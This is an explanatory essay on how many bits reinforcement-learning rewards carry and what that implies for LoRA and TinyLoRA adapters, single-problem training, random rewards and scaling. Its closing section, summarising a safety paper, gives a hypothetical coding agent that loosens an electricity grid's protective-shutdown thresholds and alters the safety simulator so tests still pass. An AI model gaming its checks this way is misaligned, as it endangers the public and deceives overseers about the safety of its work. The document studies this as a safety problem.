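Thinking Machines trained models on maths problems with a reward for correct answers, comparing low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning. Across their experiments, the adapter ranks ran from 1 to 512, and they searched for the best learning rate in each setting. The Llama-3.1-8B base model reached the same peak accuracy at rank 1 as with full fine-tuning, within the noise, on both the school-level word problems of GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, which is larger than MATH and generally harder. Training progressed almost identically at every rank they tried, and results were also similar on AIME problems from outside the training set.

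Rank did matter in supervised training on example responses. Adapters of every rank at first improved as fast as full training. Lower-rank adapters then fell behind, at a point that depended on their rank, apparently because they had run out of capacity. This kind of experiment can therefore reveal a shortage of capacity, and the reinforcement learning runs showed no sign of one.

Thinking Machines had expected this from their estimate of 320,000 bits for the MATH run. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, or almost ten per bit. The lower total of 50,400 bits, which allows for repeated attempts, gives about 60 parameters per bit.

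The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes similar results elsewhere. Tina, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, became much better at reasoning after reinforcement learning with LoRA that cost about $9. When LLaMA-7B was trained on human preferences, LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

Comparing parameters with bits requires a conversion rate. Three million parameters stored in 16 bits each can hold at most 48 million bits, but training does not control every digit. Researchers usually assume 2 bits per parameter, a figure from Allen-Zhu and Li's 2024 paper *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*. At that rate, the rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B can hold about 6 million bits, 19 times the 320,000 bits in the rewards. Supervised training could fill it with about 6 million tokens, at 1 bit per token.

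Thinking Machines point out two limits of this figure. Allen-Zhu and Li measured it on synthetic data built to contain a known amount of information. It is also the maximum after very long training, so it does not measure how quickly a model absorbs information. Applying it to LoRA further assumes that an adapter stores information as efficiently as a complete network, although an adapter can only act through the fixed weights around it. For an adapter with a dozen parameters, an average over millions of parameters is of little use, and the number of bits used to store the adapter is a safer ceiling.

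How much a model needs to learn from real data is just as hard to estimate. A model's total loss over its first pass through a dataset is an upper bound on the bits it would need to memorise the data. This overstates the capacity the model needs, because it can do well on new examples without memorising the old ones.

### Thirteen trained numbers

LoRA cannot shrink much below 3 million parameters for a model of this size, because even at rank 1 it adds a row and a column to every matrix. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduce a smaller adapter called TinyLoRA:

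1. Singular value decomposition breaks each weight matrix into rank-1 patterns, ordered by strength. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest.
2. Fixed random 2 × 2 matrices P₁ to P_u specify different ways of recombining these two patterns.
3. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which set how much of each recombination to add to the original matrix.
4. Matrices throughout the model can share the same numbers, which reduces the total to u.

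The new matrix is W′ = W + US(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ, where U, S and V come from the decomposition.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K using GRPO and a reward for exact answers. The model solved 91 per cent of the held-out problems with 13 trained parameters and 95 per cent with 120. At 16 bits each, the 13 parameters take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

The model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three epochs, so it received 90,000 rewards, or 433 for every bit in the update. But rewards for the same problem overlap. By the limit for repeated attempts, twelve verdicts on one problem carry at most log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits, about its answer. That comes to at most 27,750 bits for all the problems, and the update can hold less than 1 per cent of that.

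An update of 208 bits can store six random ten-digit numbers. That is 0.03 bits per training problem, far too little to store the answers, so whatever the model retained must apply to many problems at once. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

They tested only maths, and say the result may not hold for subjects such as science or creative writing. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters to change how high the robot holds an object while carrying it, which is also a matter of style.

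It is unclear how much the 13 numbers improved the model, because the paper gives two starting accuracies for what appears to be the same model. In the text, the baseline is 76 per cent, so reaching 91 per cent is a gain of 15 points. In the results table, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 88.2 per cent, which makes the gain about 3 points, and 76.0 per cent is the figure for the version with 3 billion parameters. The table's baselines come from an earlier study, so a different prompt or method of extracting answers could explain the discrepancy.

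The results on harder benchmarks depend less on this. For these, Morris and colleagues trained the same model on 8,523 difficult problems:

| Trained numbers | Size at 16 bits each | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 208 bits | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 3,136 bits | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
| 6,272 | 100,352 bits | 91.9 | 78.0 | 53.8 |
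| 100,352 | 1.6 million bits | 92.8 | 78.0 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 122 billion bits | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 |

Training just 13 parameters achieved two-thirds of the average gain from full training, and training 196 achieved 87 per cent. The rest needs a much larger update, since training 100,352 parameters still left the average score 0.6 points below full training.

### Supervised training at the same size

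On GSM8K, supervised training reached only 83 per cent accuracy with 13 trained parameters and 84 per cent with 120. Morris and colleagues report that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well as reinforcement learning. They argue that a worked solution does not show which of its features matter, so supervised training has to reproduce all of them, including the wording. If each solution had 100 tokens at 1 bit per token, the 7,500 solutions would contain 750,000 bits. Reinforcement learning also produces a lot of irrelevant text, but the rewards favour only the features that correlate with success, and the effects of other features tend to cancel out over many attempts.

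The experiment does not isolate this cause. The solutions for supervised training came from the dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning the model wrote its own, and Morris and colleagues note that supervised training on a model's own outputs might behave differently. The interpretation also depends on the uncertain baseline. Supervised training of 13 numbers improved the model if it started at 76 per cent, but made it worse if it started at 88.2 per cent. The second case would suggest that the model was copying a less effective way of writing solutions, rather than reaching the limit of what 13 numbers can store.

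### The same rewards need different updates

Llama models need much larger updates than Qwen models. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved on GSM8K, and it needed about 500 to reach 85 per cent. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen needs about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama to reach the same performance. They mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

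Larger models also need smaller updates. Training 16 parameters gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct 29 per cent of the average gain from full training, while training 13 gave the 7B version 66 per cent. Both models were trained on the same problems with the same reward rule, although their rewards did not carry exactly the same number of bits because their pass rates differed. The larger model needed a smaller update because it was already closer to the rewarded behaviour or easier to steer towards it, not because it had received less feedback.

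### When small adapters fall short

In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared over a dozen kinds of adapter on maths problems with pass-or-fail rewards. They argue that cutting the number of parameters too far, as they say rank-1 LoRA does, severely limits reasoning. This contradicts Thinking Machines' result.

The main comparison used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which averaged 40.5 per cent before training. Full training raised this to 44.9 per cent and LoRA at rank 32 raised it to 42.5. VeRA, which trains only scaling factors for fixed random matrices, reached only 40.7. Training only the layers that normalise the model's internal values gave 41.8.

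VeRA still trained far more parameters than TinyLoRA. A formula from Morris and colleagues gives at least 600,000 for a model of this size, which could hold 1.2 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. The run had 1,024 steps with a batch size of 128. Even if the batch size counts problems, with eight attempts at each, the rewards carried at most 1.05 million bits. VeRA therefore probably did not fail for lack of capacity.

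The learning rate is a more likely explanation. Yin and colleagues used the same rate for every method in this comparison, but Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate for full training. Morris and colleagues tried seven rates for each update size. The starting model may also matter. Yin and colleagues deliberately chose one that had already learned from examples of long reasoning, so it may have had less to gain from a simple change of style.

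Adapters with similar numbers of parameters can perform very differently. PiSSA, which has the same structure as LoRA but starts from the strongest patterns in each weight matrix, ended at 0.2 per cent. Yin and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between those patterns and the changes that reinforcement learning tends to make. But TinyLoRA works entirely through the strongest patterns and does not collapse, so their explanation is incomplete at best.

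Thinking Machines found a similar difference in supervised training, where an adapter with 0.25 billion parameters in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, did worse than one with 0.24 billion in the layers that process each token separately. The precision of each parameter also makes a difference. In one of Morris and colleagues' tests, parameters stored in 32 bits worked better than parameters stored in 16, although only half as many fit in the same space.

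If a small adapter succeeds, its size is an upper bound on how much information the model had to retain. A failed attempt doesn't establish a lower bound, because another adapter of the same size or a different learning rate might have worked.

### Does denser feedback need a higher rank?

If token scores teach a model many more bits than outcome rewards do, training on them should eventually require a larger adapter. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a Stanford course project, tested this prediction by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with GRPO. It compared three versions that differed only in their feedback: a reward for the final answer, a score for each line from an automatic step scorer, and a score for each token from a Qwen3-8B teacher. Each version was trained three times at each of five LoRA ranks and three times with full training, for 54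 runs in total.

The model solved 37.5 per cent of the test problems before training. The table shows the average percentage afterwards. For step scores it gives the peak, because those runs later collapsed:

| Rank | Outcome rewards | Step scores (peak) | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 46.7 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
| 16 | 52.7 | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| 64 | 53.7 | 48.3 | 44.0 |
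| 256 | 54.7 | 51.0 | 43.0 |
| Full training | 55.3 | 48.3 | 42.0 |

The rank needed to match full training did not rise with feedback density. Gernitis writes that every adapter's average was within one standard deviation of full training, but his figures include three exceptions. Rank 4 was well below that range with outcome rewards, and ranks 16 and 64 were slightly above it with token scores. None of these suggests that the adapters lacked capacity, since rank 1 did well with outcome rewards using a quarter of rank 4's parameters.

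Gernitis concludes that the capacity hypothesis is false. That depends on whether the feedback could have filled a rank-1 adapter in the first place. Each run had 100 steps of 16 attempts, or 1,600 attempts in total. He puts a rank-1 adapter at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of a model's parameters, which here is 170,000 to 1.7 million, or 340,000 to 3.4 million bits at 2 bits each. The table compares this capacity with the most that the feedback could carry at 1 bit per score, assuming 30 lines per response and responses at the limit of 1,536 tokens:

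| Feedback | Scores per run | Share of a rank-1 adapter's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards | 1,600 | 0.05% to 0.5% |
| Step scores | 48,000 | 1.4% to 14% |
| Token scores | 2.46 million | 72% to 720% |

A rank-1 adapter can hold several times the information in either outcome rewards or step scores, so the experiment could not have detected a rise in the rank they needed. Token scores could fill the adapter only on a generous estimate of their information. Most token scores are predictable, and the earlier 1,000-token example gave about 0.35 bits per token before accounting for any overlap. At that rate, a run would offer at most 860,000 bits, and the model would have to retain most of them to fill even a small adapter. Yet accuracy rose by only about 5 points, and Gernitis notes that the distillation runs had not reached their ceiling.

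The runs may also have been too short for rank to matter. Thinking Machines found that different ranks learn at the same speed at the start of training. Each accuracy in Gernitis's results is also uncertain by about 5 points because there were only 100 test problems, so a small disadvantage at rank 1 could have gone unnoticed.

A more sensitive test would use adapters small enough for the feedback to fill. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter with fewer than 800 parameters holds less than 1,600 bits, the most that 1,600 outcome rewards could carry at one bit each. TinyLoRA adapters can be made that small.

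### Collapse under step scores

In all 18 runs with step scores, accuracy fell to about zero by the end, at every rank and with full training. This happened because Gernitis calculated a token's advantage by adding up the normalised scores for its own line and every later one. If each line scores half a standard deviation above average, the first token of a ten-line response gets an advantage of 5, and the first token of a forty-line response gets 20. The model could therefore increase its advantage by writing more lines. The step scorer had no answer key and did not require a final answer.

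The advantages grew before the responses got longer. Their spread peaked around step 28 on average, while responses were still between 400 and 860 tokens long. At its peak, the spread was about nine times as large as with token scores, which had much the same effect as a learning rate nine times too high. Responses then lengthened until they reached the token limit, around step 70. By about step 79, the model had stopped giving final answers. Eventually, all the responses in a group were so alike that the advantages fell to almost zero.

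The runs with token scores also reached the length limit but did not collapse. Each token's score counted only for that token, so extra length did not inflate the advantages, and the teacher's long solutions still ended in an answer. Token scores were the densest of the three kinds of feedback, so density alone cannot explain the collapse.

### Compressing the update

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measure the size of an update more carefully to prove that a trained model will work on new problems. C bits can describe at most 2^C different updates. When C is small compared with the number of training problems, luck is unlikely to make any of these updates do much better on the training problems than on new ones.

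They produce a small update in four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards trains a teacher, using Qwen3.5-4B and a rank-64 adapter.
2. On-policy distillation trains a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-4B to imitate the teacher. This student has a TinyLoRA adapter with 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the model, or 3,984 in total.
3. Rounding replaces each number with one of five values.
4. A compression program encodes the resulting list. Recording the five values and how many there are takes another 84 bits.

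With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on new problems is then no more than

(1 + 1/√n) · √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / 2m) + √(ln(3/δ) / 2m₀)

below the measured accuracy. Here m is the number of training problems. The measured accuracy comes from a random sample of m₀ of them, with n responses to each. Zhu, Alur and Kang use δ = 0.05, n = 64 and m₀ = 4,096. The last column of the table results from putting their figures into the formula:

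| Subject | Training problems | Size of the update in bits | Largest shortfall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

In every subject, the guaranteed accuracy exceeds the original model's by 9 to 51 per cent. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy.

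The sizes depend on the code used to compress the updates as well as on what the model learned. In the programming and general knowledge updates, more than 80 per cent of the numbers rounded to the same value near zero, so these updates compressed well. Each of the four updates would take 12,036 bits with a simple code that uses 3 bits for every number, and 63,744 bits at 16 bits per number. All of these figures are upper bounds, and a better code might lower them.

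The guarantee also assumes that the original model did not depend on the training problems. Many of the problems come from public datasets. If Qwen's pretraining included them, the original weights would already contain some information about them, which the formula does not count.

### Token scores make better use of a tiny adapter

Zhu, Alur and Kang also trained TinyLoRA adapters directly with outcome rewards. On maths problems, distillation achieved 10 per cent higher rewards in the same number of training steps. Leaving distillation out lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15 per cent on average. The same adapter did better with other feedback, so training with outcome rewards had not reached the limit of what the adapter could hold.

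Over 200 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight responses per problem, a student produced 102,400 responses. Outcome rewards would provide one score per response, while the teacher provided one per token, up to 4,096 times as many. Training produced a set of 3,984 numbers in both cases. The comparison favours distillation because it leaves out the teacher's own training, which used another 102,400 responses.

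That teacher also had a much larger adapter. Zhu, Alur and Kang separate the capacity a model uses while searching for a good policy from the capacity needed to describe the policy it finds. Their formula measures only the capacity needed for the description, so it puts no limit on how much searching, and therefore how much feedback, came before.

Some of what the small updates encode also carries over between subjects. After training on maths, a student's guaranteed accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy. Part of this gain may come from learning the answer format, because both subjects require the final answer in a box.

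### What a small update can establish

Suppose it takes C bits on average to record an update for someone who already has the original model and the fixed parts of the adapter. In the notation of the opening section, the retained information about a target T then has two ceilings:

I(W; T | K) ≤ C and I(W; T | K) ≤ I(A, F; T | K).

The weights can retain no more information than the update can hold, or than the attempts and feedback together contain. Neither limit constrains the other, so a small C does not show that the feedback carried few bits.

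As the section on binary outcome rewards showed, an update from a single pass or fail carries at most 1 bit about the reward function, even if it changes billions of weights. A tiny update can also require a great deal of feedback. Suppose an adapter is a switch with two settings, so the update is 1 bit, and the model passes 90 per cent of the time with one setting and 91 per cent with the other. To pick the better setting with 95 per cent confidence, a learner that tests both on separate random problems needs about 4,650 attempts with each. The verdicts have a total entropy of more than 4,000 bits, nearly all of it from chance differences between problems and attempts, and carry less than 1 bit about which setting is better.

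Similarly, the 208 bits in Morris and colleagues' update are enough to describe the trained model to someone who already has Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the fixed random matrices. Some of those bits probably reflect which attempts the model happened to sample, since a different random seed could lead to different trained numbers with similar accuracy. The bits also describe only the model with 13 trained numbers. A model with all its weights trained and the same score may have retained much more, including details of the training problems that the benchmarks do not measure.

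Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, provide direct evidence that adapters of the same size can need very different amounts of feedback. They train one to eight TinyLoRA numbers without policy gradients. Their method tries a set of values, counts how many problems from a random batch the model solves, and chooses the next values using a statistical model fitted to all the results so far. To avoid overlapping verdicts, it attempts each problem only once per trial, whereas their GRPO runs made four attempts per problem.

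Averaged over the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the new method passed GRPO's final accuracy after 2,000 attempts, while GRPO used 101,000. GRPO therefore used about 50 times as many rewards to train an adapter of the same size. Accuracy here is the share of problems the model solves when it always picks its most likely next token. The new method could optimise this directly and GRPO could not, which explains part of the difference. When both methods trained for accuracy on randomly sampled responses, with equal numbers of attempts and up to four trained parameters, the new method did at least as well as GRPO.

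## How bits relate to improvement

Feedback with more bits can improve a model less than feedback with fewer. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to two methods for a type of problem, only one of which gives correct answers. It also assigns equal probability to both options for each of 50 independent yes-or-no layout conventions. A correct answer earns 1 point, and each convention the model follows earns 0.001. A style guide that specifies all 50 conventions carries 50 bits but raises the expected reward by only 0.025, because the model would already follow half of them on average. A verdict that reveals the right method carries 1 bit and raises the expected reward by 0.5, which is 20 times as much.

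### Few bits, all about the task

Beren Millidge uses a similar contrast to explain why reinforcement learning works in his July 2026 essay, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*. He accepts Ord's and Patel's estimates that outcome rewards carry far fewer bits per token than next-token prediction. But he argues that all the bits in an outcome reward concern whether an answer passes, while most of the bits in next-token prediction concern word choice, which seldom decides that. In his terms, reinforcement learning has less information but a higher signal-to-noise ratio.

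Millidge has two main pieces of evidence. First, reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining cannot. Second, a model improves less when it trains on its own successful attempts with a loss on every token than when it trains with a policy gradient. The text is the same in both cases, so he concludes that the difference comes from the objective.

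He also compares this with late pretraining, when progress stalls because noise in the gradients drowns out the remaining signal. Lowering the learning rate then makes the loss fall quickly. He suggests that reinforcement learning has a similar effect on a single kind of task, which would explain why its gains are so uneven.

Millidge concedes that a few bits are enough only if the model is already close to the rewarded behaviour. A model could not learn a language from scratch through outcome rewards, and earlier game-playing agents that started with no knowledge needed enormous amounts of practice. So developers often add "mid-training", which is next-token prediction on text that resembles the target tasks. This raises the pass rate and leaves the model less to learn from the rewards.

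The comparison with self-training is weaker evidence than it seems. Both methods depend on the same verdicts, and on any one problem, the first update from a model's correct attempts points, on average, in the same direction as the policy gradient. But self-training never uses the failed attempts, and its saved attempts later stop matching the current policy. Either difference could explain the weaker result, even if irrelevant bits played no part.

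Policy gradients are noisy too, because rewarding a passing attempt also reinforces tokens that had nothing to do with the result, and these errors average out only over many attempts. Millidge acknowledges in a footnote that the single bit may have high variance and that the better method may depend on the circumstances. He calls the account speculative and does not measure the signal-to-noise ratio of either method.

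Dense feedback can also produce fast gains. On-policy distillation, which scores every token, needed fewer than ten steps in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment. The starting model seems to matter more here than the number of bits. Millidge's point about relevance has stronger support. For example, supervised training needed much larger updates in the TinyLoRA experiments.

### The information ratio

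Lu and colleagues use a quantity called the *information ratio* to relate the cost of learning to the information gained. In its simplest form, it is

Γ = (expected regret)² / (bits gained about the target),

where *regret* is the reward an attempt loses compared with the best policy. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) describes the ratio as roughly the regret a learner incurs for each bit. In the classical theory of communication, no bit costs more to send than another. A learner has to explore to get its bits, and some cost far more than others.

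Suppose a learner needs H bits to identify its target, and the target is enough to determine the best policy. If the ratio never exceeds Γ, the total expected regret over n attempts is at most

√(Γ · H · n).

This follows because the regret of each attempt is at most the square root of the product of Γ and the bits it provides. Those bits add up to at most H, and the sum of the square roots is largest when every attempt provides H/n bits.

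In the opening example, a model that picks one of the two methods at random has an expected regret of 0.5 and gains 1 bit from the verdict. Ignoring the small rewards for layout, its ratio is 0.25. If it had to guess the one correct answer among 1,024, its expected regret would be 0.999 and the verdict would carry 0.011 bits, for a ratio of about 89. A higher H means the model has more to learn, and a higher Γ means it incurs more squared regret per bit it learns.

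The ratio can mislead if the target is poorly chosen. Suppose every attempt shows the model the style guide but no verdict, and the target is the layout. The first attempt provides 50 bits, so the ratio is 0.005, which looks 50 times better than with the verdict. From the second attempt on, the model has nothing left to learn about the layout but still picks the wrong method half the time. The ratio is then infinite, and the bound no longer limits the regret.

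This is hard to apply to language models. Regret measures the reward lost during learning, whereas a developer mostly cares about computing costs and the final policy. The ratio also depends on how much information the learner takes in, and a policy gradient may retain little of what the feedback contains.

### Training on a single problem

Training on one problem can improve a model almost as much as training on thousands, which would be surprising if the number of bits determined improvement. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem, with 1,024 attempts per step. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0 to 74.0 per cent. Training on 1,209 problems gave 75.2 per cent, and training on 7,500 gave 75.4. The three scores after training are each run's best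 on the test itself, so they are probably somewhat too high.

The problem is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The answer key has 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. If we treat these shares as the model's probabilities for what the key contains, learning that it contains 12.8 provides 4 bits. The model scored best at step 1,860, after 1.9 million attempts. Counting 1 bit per attempt would therefore give 1.9 million bits, while allowing for repetition gives 4 bits about the answer. Nobody could have predicted the 38-point gain from either number.

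Wang and colleagues also varied the answer key and the training objective. Their usual objective includes an entropy term, which encourages more varied output and needs no verdicts.

| Training on the wind problem | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Entropy term only, no reward | 63.4% |
| Policy gradient only, key 12.8 | 71.8% |
| Full objective, key 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Full objective, key 12.7 | 73.4% |
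| Full objective, key 4 | 57.0% |
| Full objective, key 929725 | 64.4% |

The model almost never answers 929725, so using it as the answer key produces almost no rewards. The run still gained 28 points, about as much as training with the entropy term alone. Results were worse with a wrong key that the model could match. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without any information from verdicts, though correct or nearly correct verdicts added about 10 points.

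Part of the gain came from fixing the format. In one test response from before training, the model repeated a stray word and never gave a final answer. Wang and colleagues say that such fixes may account for most of the improvement from some training problems, and for a similarly large share of the improvement from the full dataset. Training on the wind problem brought clear gains beyond format fixes. Correcting a habit that spoils answers to many problems takes few bits and improves all of those answers.

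Accuracy on the training problem was close to its maximum before step 100, so later verdicts were nearly all predictable, but test scores kept rising. With a different single problem, the average over six maths benchmarks rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Without the entropy term, training on the wind problem brought little improvement after about step 150, which suggests that the later gains depended more on varied output than on new information from verdicts.

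The effect depends heavily on the model. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on the wind problem raised the average score on six benchmarks from 17.5 to 19.0 per cent, while training on 1,209 problems raised it to 19.8 per cent. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) later tested the method on ten models and found consistent gains for Qwen models but, with few exceptions, none for other families.

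The choice of problem matters too. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen maths problem also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better than both the maths problem and larger datasets.

### Rewards from a coin flip

Shao and colleagues' main experiments are harder still to reconcile with bit counting. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, with several kinds of reward:

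| What earns the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the original model often gives | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin-flip reward has 1 bit of entropy, but it passes correct and wrong answers equally often, so the formula for grader errors gives zero bits about correctness. Shao and colleagues got similar gains, though at different speeds, from a coin-flip reward and from one given with probability 0.001, which has only 0.011 bits of entropy. With no rewards, the model did not change, because every advantage was zero.

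Since the rewards contained no information about correctness, the improvement must have come from elsewhere. One possible source is *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move during the updates from one batch. With random rewards, pushes up and down would otherwise cancel on average. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent in each direction:

1. A token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, and a lower limit of 0.72.
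2. If its probability drifts below 0.72, clipping removes further pushes down but still allows pushes up.
3. Nothing equivalent happens at the top, so the token becomes more likely on average.
4. A token with a probability of 0.1 can reach both its limits, 0.08 and 0.12, so clipping restrains it in both directions.

Clipping can therefore strengthen a model's existing tendencies, whatever the rewards are. For example, Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent. Before training, responses with code were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for responses without code.

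More frequent use of code can explain only part of the gain. If accuracy had stayed the same for responses with code and for those without, using code in 90 per cent of responses would have raised the total from 49.4 to 57.6 per cent, and using it every time would have raised it to 60.9. That is at most 11.5 of the 21.4 points, so the model must also have become more accurate when it used code, when it didn't, or both.

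Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems published after Qwen2.5, both rates were zero. Random rewards may therefore have made memorised answers easier to retrieve. The finding also casts doubt on the size of the gains from training on a single problem, because Wang and colleagues measured them on the same benchmark with a smaller model from the same family.

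To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. They conclude that this rules out strong mathematical ability as the explanation. But long arithmetic expressions differ from MATH-500 problems in more ways than being new, and a way of reasoning that helps on word problems may not help on arithmetic. The experiment is good evidence against a general benefit from random rewards, but it does not isolate memorisation as the explanation.

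On the 2024 AIME problems, training with random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model's training data, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Contamination of the training data with the 2024 problems would produce this pattern, but each year has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

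Some of the gain may also reflect a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat template, the fixed text that marks out a conversation, made Qwen's untrained models much less accurate. Much of the apparent improvement only brought the models back to their accuracy without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training.

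These explanations are still disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the output is. It also argues that its training data were not contaminated, because they do not appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. The test problems could still be contaminated. Gupta and Joshi describe a third position, that the clipping effect is too small to matter and the model's strength matters instead, since gains also appear outside the Qwen family. They consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

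The input also mattered in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, which gave OLMo-2 models random tokens instead of maths questions and rewarded them at random. The results depended on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens. Two versions of the model also changed by different amounts when trained on identical responses and rewards. On this account, the prompt brings out a useful behaviour that the model already has, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

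### Does low information explain how training scales?

Ord later connected his estimate of the information in outcome rewards with a claim about scaling. He estimated that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining from the same amount of computation. He also estimated that an improvement that takes 10 times as much computation in pretraining takes about 1,000 times as much (10 cubed) in reinforcement learning.

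A critic replied that the first claim does not explain the second. Suppose a benchmark score rises by 5 points with every tenfold increase in computation. If reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much computation to reach each score, its curve shifts right on a logarithmic axis, but each tenfold increase still adds 5 points. The slope becomes shallower only if information per unit of computation falls faster during reinforcement learning than during pretraining.

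The critic suggested three reasons why this might happen:

- **Accuracy rises.** Verdicts become more predictable as the pass rate approaches 100 per cent. But pretraining also has diminishing returns, and harder problems could help in both cases.
- **Attempts become longer.** Each verdict then costs more computation.
- **The model overfits.** Less of what it learns from the training problems applies to the benchmark. More and better problems would reduce this.

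The critic expected the true exponent to be between 1.5 and 2 instead of 3, and lower if attempts stayed the same length.

Ord agreed that his explanation did not quite fit and that longer attempts could account for part of the difference. The average response of DeepSeek-R1-Zero grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over 8,000 training steps, roughly one token per step. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total computation grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the computation allows only 10 times as many steps. If ability also grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in computation brings half the improvement it would if length stayed constant. Getting the same improvement therefore requires squaring the increase in computation, which is a power of 2. Ord's figure of 3 also included a factor of 1.5 from a separate estimate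 of how well models improve with more computation when answering. Without that factor, he noted, longer attempts could explain the entire difference.

The result of this calculation would be the same whether each verdict carried 1 bit or 0.01 bits, as long as that number stayed constant while attempts grew longer. The exchange therefore supports the claim that each attempt takes more resources as attempts grow longer.

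Another participant questioned whether bits and ability are related in any simple way. Even if reinforcement learning contributed only a millionth of the information in o3's weights, o3 seems to improve on GPT-4o by far more than a millionth. The figure is a guess, but the objection does not depend on the exact number.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

A model can improve on its training reward while getting worse by the standard its designer had in mind. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information the reward must contain to prevent this. They consider a designer with a true reward function r\* and an agent that maximises an approximation r̂. Both functions score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. If the designer conveys preferences in a fixed-length message, it must be at least I(r\*; r̂) bits long.

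In one example, a coding agent manages the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing safety simulations. A highly capable agent could loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. An untrained agent would be useless but harmless, because it could not get its code accepted.

Let v be the lowest average true reward that counts as safe. Let u be the average true reward from pursuing the best objective chosen without any information about r\* or the environment, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. Under the paper's conditions, a safe objective requires

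I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D(v, u) / a,

where D(v, u) = v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u)). D is larger when an arbitrary objective is less likely to lead to something safe. The *attainability* a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome, averaged over environments, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. Dividing by a reflects the need for alternatives, because the first safe outcome that the objective identifies may be impossible in practice.

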